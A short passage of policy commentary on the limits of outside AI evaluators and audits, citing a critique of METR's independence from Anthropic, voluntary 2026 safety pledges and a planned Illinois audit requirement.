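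Evaluators have limited capacity and authority. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

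The September 2026 pledges are voluntary, and so is the White House accord in which the largest American developers agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. If auditors can check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a loosely worded threshold will protect the developer in an audit too.
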